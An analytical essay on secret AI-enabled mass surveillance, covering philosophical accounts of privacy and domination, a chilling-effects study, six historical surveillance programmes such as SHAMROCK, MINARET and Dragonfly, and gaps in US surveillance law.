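The American government's definition of collecting data raises a similar problem. In *Surveillance by Algorithm*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a defence department rule that electronic data is "collected" only once it "has been processed into intelligible form". James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, compared the stored data to a library in which officials open very few of the books. But a language model that has summarised everyone's messages has opened all the books and produced summaries intelligible to anyone.

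A simple keyword search is a harder case. A computer search of a billion emails for one phone number reveals almost nothing about the people whose emails don't contain it. If that counts as a loss of privacy, so does an ordinary spam filter. It seems more sensible to say the loss grows with how much the machine infers and how easily somebody can use the result. On that view, Posner was roughly right about the sifting he described but would be wrong about case A.

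### When nobody interferes

Pettit (2026) argues in *Domination and Subordination* that people can lose freedom even when nobody interferes with them. By his definition, someone interferes with your choice if they remove an option, replace it, misrepresent it to you, or credibly threaten to do any of these. Attaching a penalty to an option counts as replacing it. Domination requires only the power to interfere more or less at will. Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it reaches the basic liberties, such as managing your own affairs, communicating, and associating with others.

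The idea comes from ancient Rome, where the opposite of a free person was a slave. A kindly master might let his slave do as he pleased, but the slave still needed the master's permission, so the Romans counted him as unfree. In Pettit's modern example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets her say what she likes. She still lacks liberty, because she can speak only as long as the employer is willing.

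Pettit says that people can be under such a power without knowing it. Someone who discovers it only afterwards will recognise that they weren't fully free at the time. But the person who holds the power must know about it. If an agency's new system can identify every anonymous critic of the government, the agency doesn't dominate those critics through it until somebody there realises what the system can do.

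The example of the kindly master is less convincing when the surveillance is secret. *Being Free, Feeling Free* describes a traditional reason for calling a kindly master's slave unfree, which is that he lives in permanent uncertainty and so flatters his master, tries to guess his master's wishes, and lowers his own ambitions. He does this because he knows he has a master. People who have never heard of the system in case A don't behave this way, so the agency's power over them is the only remaining reason to call them unfree.

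Some philosophers doubt that this is enough. Niko Kolodny thinks people's main complaint in such relationships is being set beneath another person, which he calls subordination. Pettit reads him as saying that subordination requires the people involved to be aware of the difference in power and respond to it. On that reading, someone whom an agency secretly watches and leaves alone would have no complaint of subordination, although Kolodny allows that being subject to another's power may be objectionable too.

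*A republican account of the value of privacy* (Roberts, 2015) applies Pettit's kind of freedom to surveillance. ("Republican" here refers to the Roman tradition, not the American party.) Roberts distinguishes people who suffer interference because they lost privacy, people who know they lost it but suffer no interference, and people who neither know they lost it nor suffer interference. He argues that domination explains why privacy is valuable to all three groups. His later thesis, *Privacy in the republic* (2019), treats privacy as protection against domination.

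Privacy protects people because information makes existing powers much more useful. A tax agency could always audit a protest organiser, but if his books were in order, the audit would only take up some of his time. If the agency already knows which year he underpaid and by how much, it can ruin him whenever it likes. This knowledge gives the agency more power over him even though its legal powers haven't changed.

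An obvious objection is that this makes every concealed capability a wrong, including a locksmith's ability to enter his neighbours' houses and any rich government's ability to build a surveillance system. *How to be free when the state is watching* (2025) argues that a state's likely capacity for mass surveillance can dominate citizens even if the state never uses it. Kolodny takes the objection further, arguing that if the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination, any group of strangers who might band together against you already dominates you, and nobody could ever be free.

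Pettit answers by distinguishing an existing agent's power to interfere with you now from the possibility that some agent will acquire that power later. He considers only the present power to be domination, and the possibility a risk of it. So an agency that has the system running dominates people, but a government that could build one in five years doesn't. *How to be free when the state is watching* goes further than Pettit would if its "likely capacity" includes systems that a state has yet to acquire.

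Some cases fall in between. An agency might have the whole country's messages in storage and lack only a suitable model, which it could license tomorrow by signing a contract. Pettit's distinction doesn't settle how small the remaining step must be for a power to count as present, though an agency that knows it can take that step whenever it likes seems close enough.

The holder must also be able to use the power more or less at will. The locksmith can't, because he would face the police and his neighbours' contempt. Pettit thinks citizens can similarly restrain a state if they share control over it, through elections and by challenging officials in court, in the press and on the streets. His test is that when a decision goes against someone, such as a plan to build a prison near her house, she should have good reason to think it was just tough luck and not necessarily the result of official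 hostility.

A secret system could make a hostile decision look like one that passes this test. The organiser in case A would probably mistake his audit for bad luck, and he can't contest what he doesn't know about. But concealment from the person affected isn't always domination. Police who need a warrant from an independent judge can't tap a suspect's phone at will, even though they don't tell him about the tap. The agency in case A has told the legislature's committee only about "improved analytical tools", so it faces no comparable check on how it uses the system.

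People still disagree about whether unused power is bad in itself. Pettit thinks people have two reasons to object to it, the chance that somebody will use it and the fact that somebody has it. A sceptic has to accept that a secret power over millions of people carries a serious risk, but can deny that anything else is wrong with it. No experiment could settle this, because the disagreement is about what matters.

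### When nobody knows

People sometimes avoid lawful activities because they fear that the government is watching, which lawyers call a chilling effect. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) looked for one among Wikipedia readers. He chose 48 English-language articles that matched terrorism-related keywords on a US Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "eco-terrorism". He counted the articles' monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, which totaled more than 81 million. Roughly halfway through that period, in June 2013, newspapers began reporting on the National Security Agency's internet surveillance.

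Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before the reports to 2.25 million afterwards. Penney calls this a drop of 19.5%, though his figures give 19%. A simple average can't separate a sudden fall from a gradual one, so he also fitted a model of this form:

Y = a + b × t + c × D + d × s

Y is the number of views in a month, and t is the number of months since the study began. D is 0 before the reports and 1 after them, and s is the number of months since they appeared. The number c is the sudden change in views in June 2013, and d is any change in the monthly trend.

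| Articles | Sudden change in monthly views | Share of actual or predicted views in May 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | −995,085 | 34% |
| The same without "Hamas" | −693,617 | 24% |
| The 30 most privacy-sensitive | −225,867 | 26% |
| Domestic security, without two outliers | −90,921 | 19%, not statistically significant |
| Infrastructure | −12,721 | 2%, not statistically significant |

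Penney removed the article on Hamas because its views shot up during two wars in Gaza, and the evidence for a lasting effect depends on that removal. Views of the remaining articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards. When the Hamas article is included, there is no significant change in the trend.

Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), announcing the study, reports a drop of nearly 30% in views of the articles studied, but views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% in the same month. Subtracting this from the 24% fall when the "Hamas" article is excluded and the 26% fall for the most sensitive articles leaves 9 and 11 percentage points that might be due to the news about surveillance. Penney compares this with another study that found a 5% drop in Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms.

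Even a fall of 9 to 11 points is uncertain. Views of the domestic security articles fell by 19%, not far from the 26% fall for the most sensitive terrorism articles. When Penney corrected for the similarity between neighbouring months, the gap widened to 7% against 25%, which supports his explanation. But he had no true control group, because the news could affect any reader, and he counted page views rather than people. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the reports, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal.

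If Penney is right, he measured the effect of finding out about surveillance. The National Security Agency was already running its programme throughout the 17 months before June 2013, while views of the terrorism articles were rising. Readers seem to have changed their behaviour when newspapers reported the surveillance, not when it began. The study can't show the effect of secret surveillance because it has no period without surveillance for comparison.

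The premise about behaviour therefore holds, but merely suspecting surveillance can be enough to change how people act. Macnish gives the example of Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which inmates can never tell whether the warder is looking, so they behave as if he always is.

Secret surveillance can harm people even if it doesn't change their behaviour, because they don't know to protect themselves. Someone who knows that an agency reads her messages can save a sensitive conversation for a walk in the park. If she doesn't know, she will put it in writing, and the agency will learn more about her. Secrecy may also only postpone the chilling effect. If a system is discovered after ten years, people will learn that it holds ten years of their unguarded messages, which they can't take back.

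### What this means for cases A and B

In case A, the agency interferes with the organisers and suspected sources it acts against, which makes them less free even if they never learn why. Almost everyone else loses privacy too. On the control account, they lose it when the agency intercepts their messages, and on a sensible version of the access account, they lose it when the model reads those messages. On Pettit's view, they also live under a power that the agency can use against them at will. They don't suffer a chilling effect, so they go on speaking and reading as freely as before.

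Case B is harder to judge because the company's customers chose to talk to a machine. The public model has to read their questions to answer them, so machine reading alone can't be what wrongs them. But they didn't agree to let a secret model search their conversations for people who might obstruct the company. The company also has less power over most of them than a government would. It can still give them slanted answers, which is interference by Pettit's definition because it misrepresents their options.

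The regulator with debts is a borderline case. When a firm friendly to the company offers her a better job, she gains an option and loses none. But she thinks the firm wants her skills, when the company wants her gone before the vote. If knowing this would have changed her decision, the company has interfered by misrepresenting the offer. If she would have taken the job anyway, it is hard to say that she has lost any freedom, and the harm falls on the people who relied on her vote.

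Suppose the agency in case A never abuses its system. Its officials are decent people who look only for terrorists, and they stop several attacks. This is far better than the original case, and the lives saved may be worth a considerable loss of privacy. Pettit compares such situations to the marriage of Torvald and Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Even if Torvald has nothing but goodwill towards Nora, the law gives him power over her, and she depends on his goodwill lasting. Only a change in the law would free her from that power.

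Future officials must also share the current agency's goodwill, because officials retire and governments lose elections while the stored messages remain. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that somebody in charge begins to misuse the system. The chance that this happens within 20 years is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, though the real chance could be much lower or higher. Citizens who knew about the system could decide whether to accept that risk in exchange for protection from terrorism, but in case A about two hundred people have made that decision for them.

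## What happened with earlier secret surveillance programmes?

Earlier secret surveillance programmes often ran for years or decades, and the public usually learned about them from insiders and reporters before any official body spoke publicly about them. Governments ran four of the six programmes described here, and companies ran the other two. None used anything like superhuman AI, so they are only a rough guide to how long such a system would stay hidden. They are better evidence about who finds out, who tells the public, and who knows but keeps quiet.

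### SHAMROCK

From August 1945 to May 1975, three American telegraph companies gave the government copies of international telegrams in a programme code-named SHAMROCK. The main record is *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, a report by the Church Committee, a Senate committee under Frank Church that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. RCA Global and ITT World Communications handed over nearly all their international traffic, while Western Union International copied only certain foreign messages. In the programme's last two or three years, National Security Agency analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

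The companies' lawyers advised them not to take part, and ITT refused at first. The Army's representatives then suggested to an ITT vice-president that his company wouldn't want to be the only one not cooperating. ITT agreed, on condition that the Attorney General found the programme legal. The committee found no proof that he did, but the copying began within weeks. In 1947, the Secretary of Defense assured executives that they wouldn't face prosecution, but warned that he couldn't bind his successors. The next year he quietly asked Congress to change the law. A Senate committee discussed the amendment in private, but the Defense Department didn't want a debate on the Senate floor, and the bill went no further.

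In the early years, only two or three people in each company knew about the arrangement. Many National Security Agency employees later knew about it, but only three people at a time were responsible for it: the director, his deputy and one manager. Louis Tordella, the deputy director from 1958 to 1974, thought no president after Truman had known. The companies assumed that the agency read only foreign governments' messages, and never asked. When RCA switched from paper to magnetic tape in the early 1960s, the agency began sorting its telegrams by computer, which made it practical to pick out those of particular Americans. In 1968, executives at Western Union International found a microfilm machine in their transmission room and asked the courier about it. He said he was from the Department of Defense and didn't know what happened to the film.

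Snider, one of the committee's lawyers, describes in *Recollections of the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* how he and a colleague spent weeks finding nothing. The retired National Security Agency (NSA) employees they spoke to knew of no spying on Americans. The investigators' first lead came in May 1975, from a list of past abuses that the CIA had compiled from its employees' recollections. The list included a New York office for copying telegrams. The NSA put off explaining this until newspapers printed parts of the story that summer. An official then told Snider, wrongly, that in practice nobody looked at Americans' telegrams.

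By then the Secretary of Defense had ended SHAMROCK. The agency's reasons were that it produced little of value and the risk of exposure had grown. President Ford phoned senators to ask them not to publish the committee's findings, but they voted to publish anyway, and Church read out the report in November 1975. Customers later sued the companies.

### MINARET

MINARET was the code name for a watch list of people whose international messages the National Security Agency picked out and passed to other agencies. It began in the early 1960s with a few names, mostly of people dealing with Cuba. In 1967, the Army asked whether foreign governments were behind the antiwar and civil rights movements, and the list grew. Over the next six years it held about 1,200 American names, roughly 950 of them from the FBI. The list included radicals, celebrities and ordinary people who had joined protests.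 The intercepted messages included one about a peace concert and one that mentioned a senator's wife. The agency sent out about 2,000 reports, but the Church Committee found no evidence of significant foreign control.

The FBI, the CIA, the Secret Service and military intelligence all supplied names. The agency said it told two Attorneys General and two Secretaries of Defense that it was monitoring Americans, and none of them stopped it. The agency kept these reports more secret than its ordinary foreign intelligence. Staff left the agency's name off them, gave them no serial numbers and kept them out of the normal files. The agency's director later said these controls had significantly reduced the reports' value.

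Government lawyers ended the programme two years before the public heard of it. In 1972, the Supreme Court ruled that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, even for national security. The following year, a Justice Department official discovered the watch list when he had to find out whether any agency had eavesdropped on the defendants in a criminal case. The government dropped the prosecution rather than describe the list in court. The Attorney General called the list legally questionable, and the agency stopped accepting Americans' names in the autumn of 1973.

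The agency's director described the list publicly at a hearing in October 1975, transcribed in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1975). Church remarked there that most Americans didn't even know the agency's name. Congress responded to the scandals by creating a permanent Senate intelligence committee and, in 1978, a secret court to approve wiretaps for foreign intelligence. Snider, who later became the CIA's inspector general, thought the National Security Agency had become scrupulous about Americans' messages, a view he published before September 2001.

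### Crypto AG

In 1970, the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments around the world. Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair* explains that the machines contained changes that let the two agencies break the customers' codes. The BND sold its share in the 1990s, and the CIA stayed until the company closed in 2018.

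Crypto AG's targets were governments, their armies and their diplomats, not the general population. It is relevant because customers paid for a product that secretly served somebody else, much as Forethought fears AI systems with secret loyalties might. Most of the company's staff didn't know about this. In 1992, Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing about the owners. After his release he told reporters about his suspicions, and in 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* reported that American intelligence had rigged the machines. The company denied it, and many governments kept buying its machines.

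The secret came out fully in February 2020, after about fifty years, when American, German and Swiss journalists obtained an internal CIA history of the operation. Business Recorder reports that a Swiss parliamentary inquiry followed. It found that the Swiss intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company, and had later used that knowledge to gather intelligence itself. According to SecurityWeek, the Swiss government learned of this only in late 2019, but Swissinfo has reported that the government officially learned of it in 1993. The company no longer existed by the time of the inquiry, so there was little left to change, but the inquiry raised concerns about gaps in the government's control of its intelligence service.

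### American phone records

In late 2001, after the September 11 attacks, the National Security Agency began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records gave the date, time and length of each call and the numbers involved, but not what anyone said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) explains how analysts used them. One of 22 designated officials first had to find a reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism. An analyst could then look up that number's contacts, their contacts, and their contacts' contacts. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one suspicious number would lead to about a million others (100 + 100² + 100³).

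Many people with a duty to supervise the programme knew about it. President Bush reauthorised it every thirty to forty-five days until 2006. After that, the court that Congress had created following the Church Committee renewed its approval about every ninety days. The judges heard only from the government. Members of the congressional intelligence committees also knew. One of them, Senator Ron Wyden, warned in 2011 that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government interpreted the law, but secrecy rules prevented him from explaining what he meant. *USA Today* reported in 2006 that the agency was building a huge database of calls, but the government didn't confirm it.

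On 5 June 2013, *The Guardian* published the first article based on documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. It also published the evidence, a secret court order to the phone company Verizon, and within days the government confirmed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The programme had been secret for about eleven and a half years. In August 2013, a judge of the secret court wrote its first opinion explaining why the programme was legal, seven years after the court first approved it.

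The Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, had little chance of finding the programme earlier, because it had no members from early 2008 to August 2012 and its chairman took office a week before the first article. Once it had access to classified files, it couldn't identify "a single instance" in which the phone records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In one case, the records arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, but he wasn't planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. The board concluded, by three votes to two, that the law didn't authorise the programme. It found no evidence of deliberate misuse, which distinguishes the programme from MINARET.

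A year later, Common Dreams (2015) reported that the government still hadn't carried out the board's recommendation to end the collection. In May 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it, and in June Congress passed a law that left the records with the phone companies. Snowden, whom the government had charged under the Espionage Act, stayed in Russia.

### Clearview AI

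Clearview AI, a small American company, copied more than three billion photographs from Facebook, YouTube and millions of other websites without asking the people in them. A police officer could upload a picture of a stranger's face and get other photographs of the same person, with links to the pages they came from, which often gave a name.

The company said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using the system in about a year. The people whose faces officers searched generally didn't know about it. A researcher who had sent public-records requests to police departments received a legal memo about the company and passed it to Kashmir Hill, a reporter at *The New York Times*. Hill asked several officers to run her photograph through the system. Company representatives soon called the officers to ask whether they were talking to the media.

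Her article appeared in January 2020. The company then faced lawsuits, and European privacy regulators fined it. In a 2022 settlement, it agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private businesses in the United States. It continued to sell access to police, and its collection has since grown to tens of billions of photographs.

### Dragonfly

Google began work on Dragonfly, its censored search engine for China, in spring 2017, according to *Google China Censored Search Coverage* (Gallagher, 2018). To build Dragonfly's blacklists, Google's engineers studied what people in China typed into the search box of 265.com, a Beijing-based website that the company owned, according to *Google reportedly halts Chinese data collection program after ongoing pressure from employees* (Gallagher, 2018).

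Early reports said a few hundred of Google's roughly 88,000 employees knew about the project. Four people who had worked on it told The Intercept (2018) that executives kept some of the company's privacy and security staff out of key meetings. Three of the four still worked at Google and spoke anonymously. The Intercept made the project public on 1 August 2018, about sixteen months after it began, by publishing details from internal documents.

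Employees, senators and human rights groups protested against Dragonfly. *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google’s Official Story on China* (Gallagher, 2018) reports that Vice President Mike Pence also told Google to stop. But two sources told The Intercept (2018) that the decisive complaints came from the company's privacy team, which had not been told about the system using 265.com. Google shut that system down, which left the engineers without the data they needed. *Google Has ‘Terminated’ Project Dragonfly, Its Censored Chinese Search Engine* (Harding, 2019) reports that a Google vice-president told a Senate hearing in July 2019 that the project was over. Dragonfly is the only one of the six that insiders stopped before it reached the public.

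### How the six came out

| Programme | What it collected | Who knew | How long it stayed secret | How it came out | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | International telegrams | A few people at three companies, agency staff, some officials and legislators | 30 years | The CIA's list of its own abuses, press leaks, then a Senate committee | The programme ended in 1975, and Congress tightened oversight |
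| MINARET | Messages of about 1,200 listed Americans | Several agencies and four cabinet members | 8 years from its expansion in 1967 | Government lawyers found it, and a Senate committee made it public | The programme ended in 1973, before the public knew |
| Crypto AG | Governments' coded messages | The CIA, the BND and a few staff, with Swiss intelligence from 1993 | About 50 years | Journalists with an internal CIA history | A Swiss inquiry, after the company had closed |
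| Phone records | Records of most Americans' calls | The agency, phone companies, a secret court, some legislators | About 11½ years | A contractor with documents | Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 |
| Clearview AI | Over 3 billion photographs | The company and more than 600 police and other agencies | About a year of police use | A public-records request and a reporter | Settlements and fines, but police use continued |
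| Dragonfly | Chinese users' searches, to build blacklists | A few hundred employees | About 16 months | Employees who spoke to a reporter | Google abandoned it |

Formal oversight gave the public its first solid information about only one of the six programmes, MINARET. The Church Committee could demand and publish documents, but it needed the CIA's list to know what to ask for. Courts exposed none of the programmes to the public, though a criminal case led officials to MINARET.

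Yet some officials did know about these programmes, and either accepted them or felt unable to tell anyone. A few senators had heard about the telegraph companies in 1948, Attorneys General knew about MINARET, and judges approved the collection of phone records for seven years. The Oversight Board noted in 2014 that almost all of the government's new openness about surveillance concerned programmes that had already leaked.

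Official documents seem to matter more in exposing a secret programme than the number of people who know about it. Crypto AG and the phone programme both survived largely accurate newspaper reports, and ended or became undeniable only when journalists had official papers. The cases also differ too much to fit a single leak rate per person, as in Grimes's formula. SHAMROCK lasted thirty years even though many employees knew about it, while Dragonfly lasted sixteen months with a few hundred people aware of it. Google's engineers could talk to a reporter without risking prison, and many of them thought the project was wrong.

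### The programmes nobody has found

These six cases can't show how long surveillance programmes usually stay secret, because only exposed programmes can be counted. If governments had started 100 secret programmes in 1990 and each had a 2% chance of exposure every year, about 52 would have been exposed by 2026 (1 − 0.98^36 is 0.52), after an average of about 16 years. Somebody who studied only those 52 would think that programmes stay secret for about 16 years on average, when the true average for all 100 would be 50 years.

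The same problem affects any count of who exposes secret programmes. A programme that an inspector or a government lawyer stops quietly may never appear on any list. MINARET would be missing if the Church Committee hadn't investigated two years after it ended. Formal oversight may therefore work more often than the record shows. Leaks may also look more effective than they are, since nobody can count the times an insider considered talking and decided against it.

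The six cases are also famous, and a list of obscure ones might look different. The two company projects became public much sooner than the government programmes, but two examples can't establish that companies are worse at keeping secrets, especially since the table can't include company projects that are still secret.

### What AI would change

In a 2023 statement to the Senate Homeland Security Committee, Senator Rand Paul recalled Church's warning that the government's technology could leave Americans with "no place to hide". Paul claimed that AI would make secret surveillance easier to carry out and harder to detect. He gave no evidence about detection, but the older cases suggest where he might be right.

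AI would make the reading cheaper. Analysts reviewed 150,000 telegrams a month. At a generous 200 tokens each, a model could read a month's telegrams for about $3, using the price of $0.10 per million tokens assumed earlier. RCA's switch to magnetic tape had a similar but smaller effect. The programme already had the telegrams, but computers made it practical to search them for Americans. An agency that already stores messages for one purpose could likewise add a model and use them for another, without asking a telegraph company for anything new.

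It would also remove some physical traces. SHAMROCK needed couriers, microfilm machines and a rented Manhattan office that the CIA disguised as a television tape business. A company that searches its own customers' conversations, as in case B, needs none of these. It may also need fewer engineers like the ones who exposed Dragonfly. But somebody would still have to give the instructions, and the company's privacy reviewers might still object when they found out they had been left out.

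Perhaps the most worrying precedent is that Clearview phoned the officers who had searched for Hill's face. The company had used its own records to spot a reporter's investigation while it was going on. The system in case A could do this much more widely, because it already reads the messages of reporters and the officials they talk to.

Investigators could use AI too. Snider's committee had finished most of its work on SHAMROCK by March 1976, when the National Security Agency first reported a file that a junior employee had kept. With access to a modern agency's digital archive, a model could probably find such a file quickly. It would have much more trouble finding reports like MINARET's, which the agency deliberately kept out of its files.

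## Would existing law reach a secret system?

Existing law forbids several things that the agency and the company in cases A and B do, but it would rarely expose their secret systems. Most of the protections work only if somebody outside the project knows enough to use them, such as a judge who receives a warrant application or a citizen who sues. The newest AI laws require companies to consider the risks of models they use only in-house, but the American ones define those risks as mass casualties or enormous damage, so a company could comply fully without mentioning surveillance.

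### What an American agency may search or buy

If the agency in case A is American, the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution is the main limit on it. It bans unreasonable searches by the government, so officials usually need a warrant from a judge, based on probable cause. Since 1967, the Supreme Court has treated an intrusion as a search if it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. In the 1970s, the court decided that people have no such expectation about information they give to a third party, such as their bank records or the phone numbers they dial.

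The court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained months of a robbery suspect's location records from his phone companies without a warrant. Five of the nine justices held that the FBI needed a warrant, because these records reveal a great deal about a person's life and anyone who carries a phone creates them. The majority called its decision narrow and left open what the government may do for national security.

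In that case, the government had compelled the companies to hand over the records. An agency that buys location data from a broker isn't compelling anyone, and some agencies have concluded that they don't need a warrant to do so. A 1986 law, the Stored Communications Act, bars phone and internet companies from voluntarily giving their customers' records to the government, but it doesn't cover most data brokers, who get similar information from apps. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop the government from buying data that it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House of Representatives passed it in 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but it never became law, and in June 2026 Guariglia was still urging Congress to enact it. The agency in case A could therefore probably buy the whole country's phone locations without going to a judge.

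Even this bill would only restrict how the government gets data. Once an agency lawfully holds a set of records, it generally doesn't need anyone's permission to draw conclusions from them. One argument for requiring permission comes from *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which five justices suggested in separate opinions that tracking a car for weeks could count as a search even though anybody could have watched each journey. By the same reasoning, an agency might be conducting a search when it uses a model to combine thousands of lawfully obtained records into a detailed picture of someone's private life. A court that accepted this argument would have to decide how many records make it a search, and it would first need a case in which somebody knew that the model had been used this way.

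### Section 702, repealed but still running

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let American agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a separate court order for each target. Instead, the secret FISA Court approved the government's general procedures once a year. The targets had to be non-Americans outside the United States. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) quotes official figures of about 350,000 targets in 2025. When a target corresponded with an American, the agencies got both sides of the conversation.

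Congress allowed Section 702 to expire in June 2026. The House had voted in April to extend it to 2029, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. On 11 June, Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that the House had failed to pass even a short extension. Democrats objected to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026), and some Republicans wanted a warrant requirement.

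But surveillance under Section 702 continued after the repeal. Under the law's transition rules, orders that the court issued before the repeal stay in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court reportedly approved another year of collection in March 2026, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. Companies must still hand over messages, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has testified that the repeal caused no substantial drop in collection.

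In mid-November, negotiators still hadn't decided whether to put a renewal into the annual defence bill. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Jim Himes, who is expected to chair the House intelligence committee from January, has warned Republicans that a Democratic Congress would pass a very different version.

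Much of the argument is about the FBI's power to search the collected messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant. CSIS's *Section 702* argues that the government doesn't need a warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as an FBI agent investigating tax fraud doesn't need one to read tax returns. The FISA Court has accepted this view four times. Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter that favours a warrant requirement, cites courts that disagreed. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that such a search is a separate event from collecting the messages under the Fourth Amendment. A judge in Brooklyn then ruled that the FBI had violated the amendment by searching for one US resident's messages without a warrant, although she still allowed the evidence.

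The comparison with tax returns fits case A badly, because the agency's model reads every file before anyone is under suspicion. The comparison assumes that an official has some reason to open a particular file, which was a fair assumption when opening files took time.

The FBI's count of its searches for Americans fell about 94%, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. But the count includes only what the FBI records as a search. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, testified that the FBI doesn't track all its searches and that the real number may be much higher. An advocacy article, Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, cites press reports of an unpublished FISA Court ruling. The court reportedly criticised the government for using filtering tools to pull up Americans' messages without logging this as a search.

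AI could make the count even less informative. Section 702 defines a query as the use of search terms to retrieve communications by or about Americans. Suppose a model summarises every message as it arrives, and an official later reads the summaries. Nobody has typed in an American's name, so an agency lawyer could argue that there has been no query. The FISA Court might well reject this argument, but would hear it only if the agency disclosed what the model was doing.

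Section 702 couldn't supply a whole country's messages, though. If each target wrote to ten Americans, and no two targets wrote to the same one, the agencies would have messages from about 3.5 million Americans, or 1% of the population. They could also obtain some chatbot conversations. Goitein says a 2024 amendment lets the government demand help from a "dizzying range" of companies, and a company that stores foreign users' questions to its AI would probably be one of them.

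If Congress doesn't renew Section 702, the agencies will generally need a separate order for each target once the current approval expires. To get one, they will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which an ordinary protest organiser is not. Wiretapping people inside the United States without a court order or another legal basis is a crime, so the agency in case A would be breaking the law if it intercepted domestic messages wholesale, whether or not Congress renews Section 702.

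### Surveillance under a presidential order

The agency can get messages more easily overseas. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, sets the rules for most intelligence collection that FISA doesn't cover, including most interception abroad. No judge approves this surveillance. The Attorney General approves each agency's procedures for handling information about Americans, and the agencies largely supervise themselves.

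Americans' messages often pass through foreign cables and data centres, where an agency that collects in bulk will pick them up. A 2014 statute generally lets agencies keep such messages for no more than five years. One exception covers encrypted messages, which an agency may keep longer in case it learns to read them.

A president can also change the order without asking Congress. In 2007, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse revealed Justice Department opinions saying that a president who departs from an executive order in effect modifies it rather than violating it, and needn't announce the change. If that is right, the published order may not show the rules that the agency in case A follows.

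The lapse of Section 702 could make Executive Order 12333 more important. According to the Congressional Research Service, two Senate committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, wrote to the administration in June 2026 asking it to draft a new executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Congress's sunset clause also repealed neighbouring sections of FISA that required a court order to target an American abroad for surveillance. Before 2008, the Attorney General approved such surveillance under Executive Order 12333, and that seems to be the fallback again for any new targets.

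### Limits on how an agency uses what it learns

Several laws would forbid what the agency in case A does with its results, even if it collected all the data lawfully.

It is a crime for the president, White House staff or most cabinet members to ask the tax agency to audit a particular person. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their freedom of speech, religion or assembly. The Act makes exceptions for records that a statute authorises and for genuine law enforcement, but neither would obviously cover a ranking of peaceful protest groups. The National Security Act forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or the media.

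These rules are fairly strong on paper. An official in case A could try to get around the rule on audits by having a junior colleague pass on an anonymous tip. A court that knew why he had done it would probably object, but the court wouldn't know. The organiser could try to show that the agency chose him for his politics, but under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a defendant who claims selective prosecution can't demand the government's files on the question until he produces some evidence that it spared similar people. In case A, that evidence is in confidential tax records and in the system itself.

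### Who in the government has to know

The National Security Act requires the president to keep the intelligence committees of both houses "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. A system like the one in case A is surely significant. But the law allows for the protection of sensitive sources and methods, sets no penalty for a vague briefing, and doesn't specify how much detail is enough. The agency could say that it told the committees about "improved analytical tools". A court is unlikely to decide whether that was enough, because judges usually leave such disputes to Congress and the president.

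The armed forces can restrict knowledge further with a special access programme, a classified project that only people on its access list may know about, whatever their general clearance. The Defense Department must report on these programmes to the defence committees every year and normally has to give them 30 days' notice before starting a new one. For the most sensitive programmes, the secretary of defence can withhold information from the regular report and give it to only eight people, the chair and senior opposition member of each of four committees and subcommittees. The government could therefore lawfully run a secret AI project without the other 527 members of Congress knowing about it.

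Such a briefing would be better than none, since eight senior legislators can ask questions and threaten to cut funding. But they couldn't easily consult an outside expert about what the system could do. A legislator who is told that a model "supports analysts" may not realise that it has read everyone's messages.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which found the phone records programme unlawful in 2014, could in principle do better, because its members and staff specialise in these questions and can see classified files. But the board is in poor condition, and its remit is counterterrorism, so it might have no authority over a system that the agency described as a tool for catching leakers.

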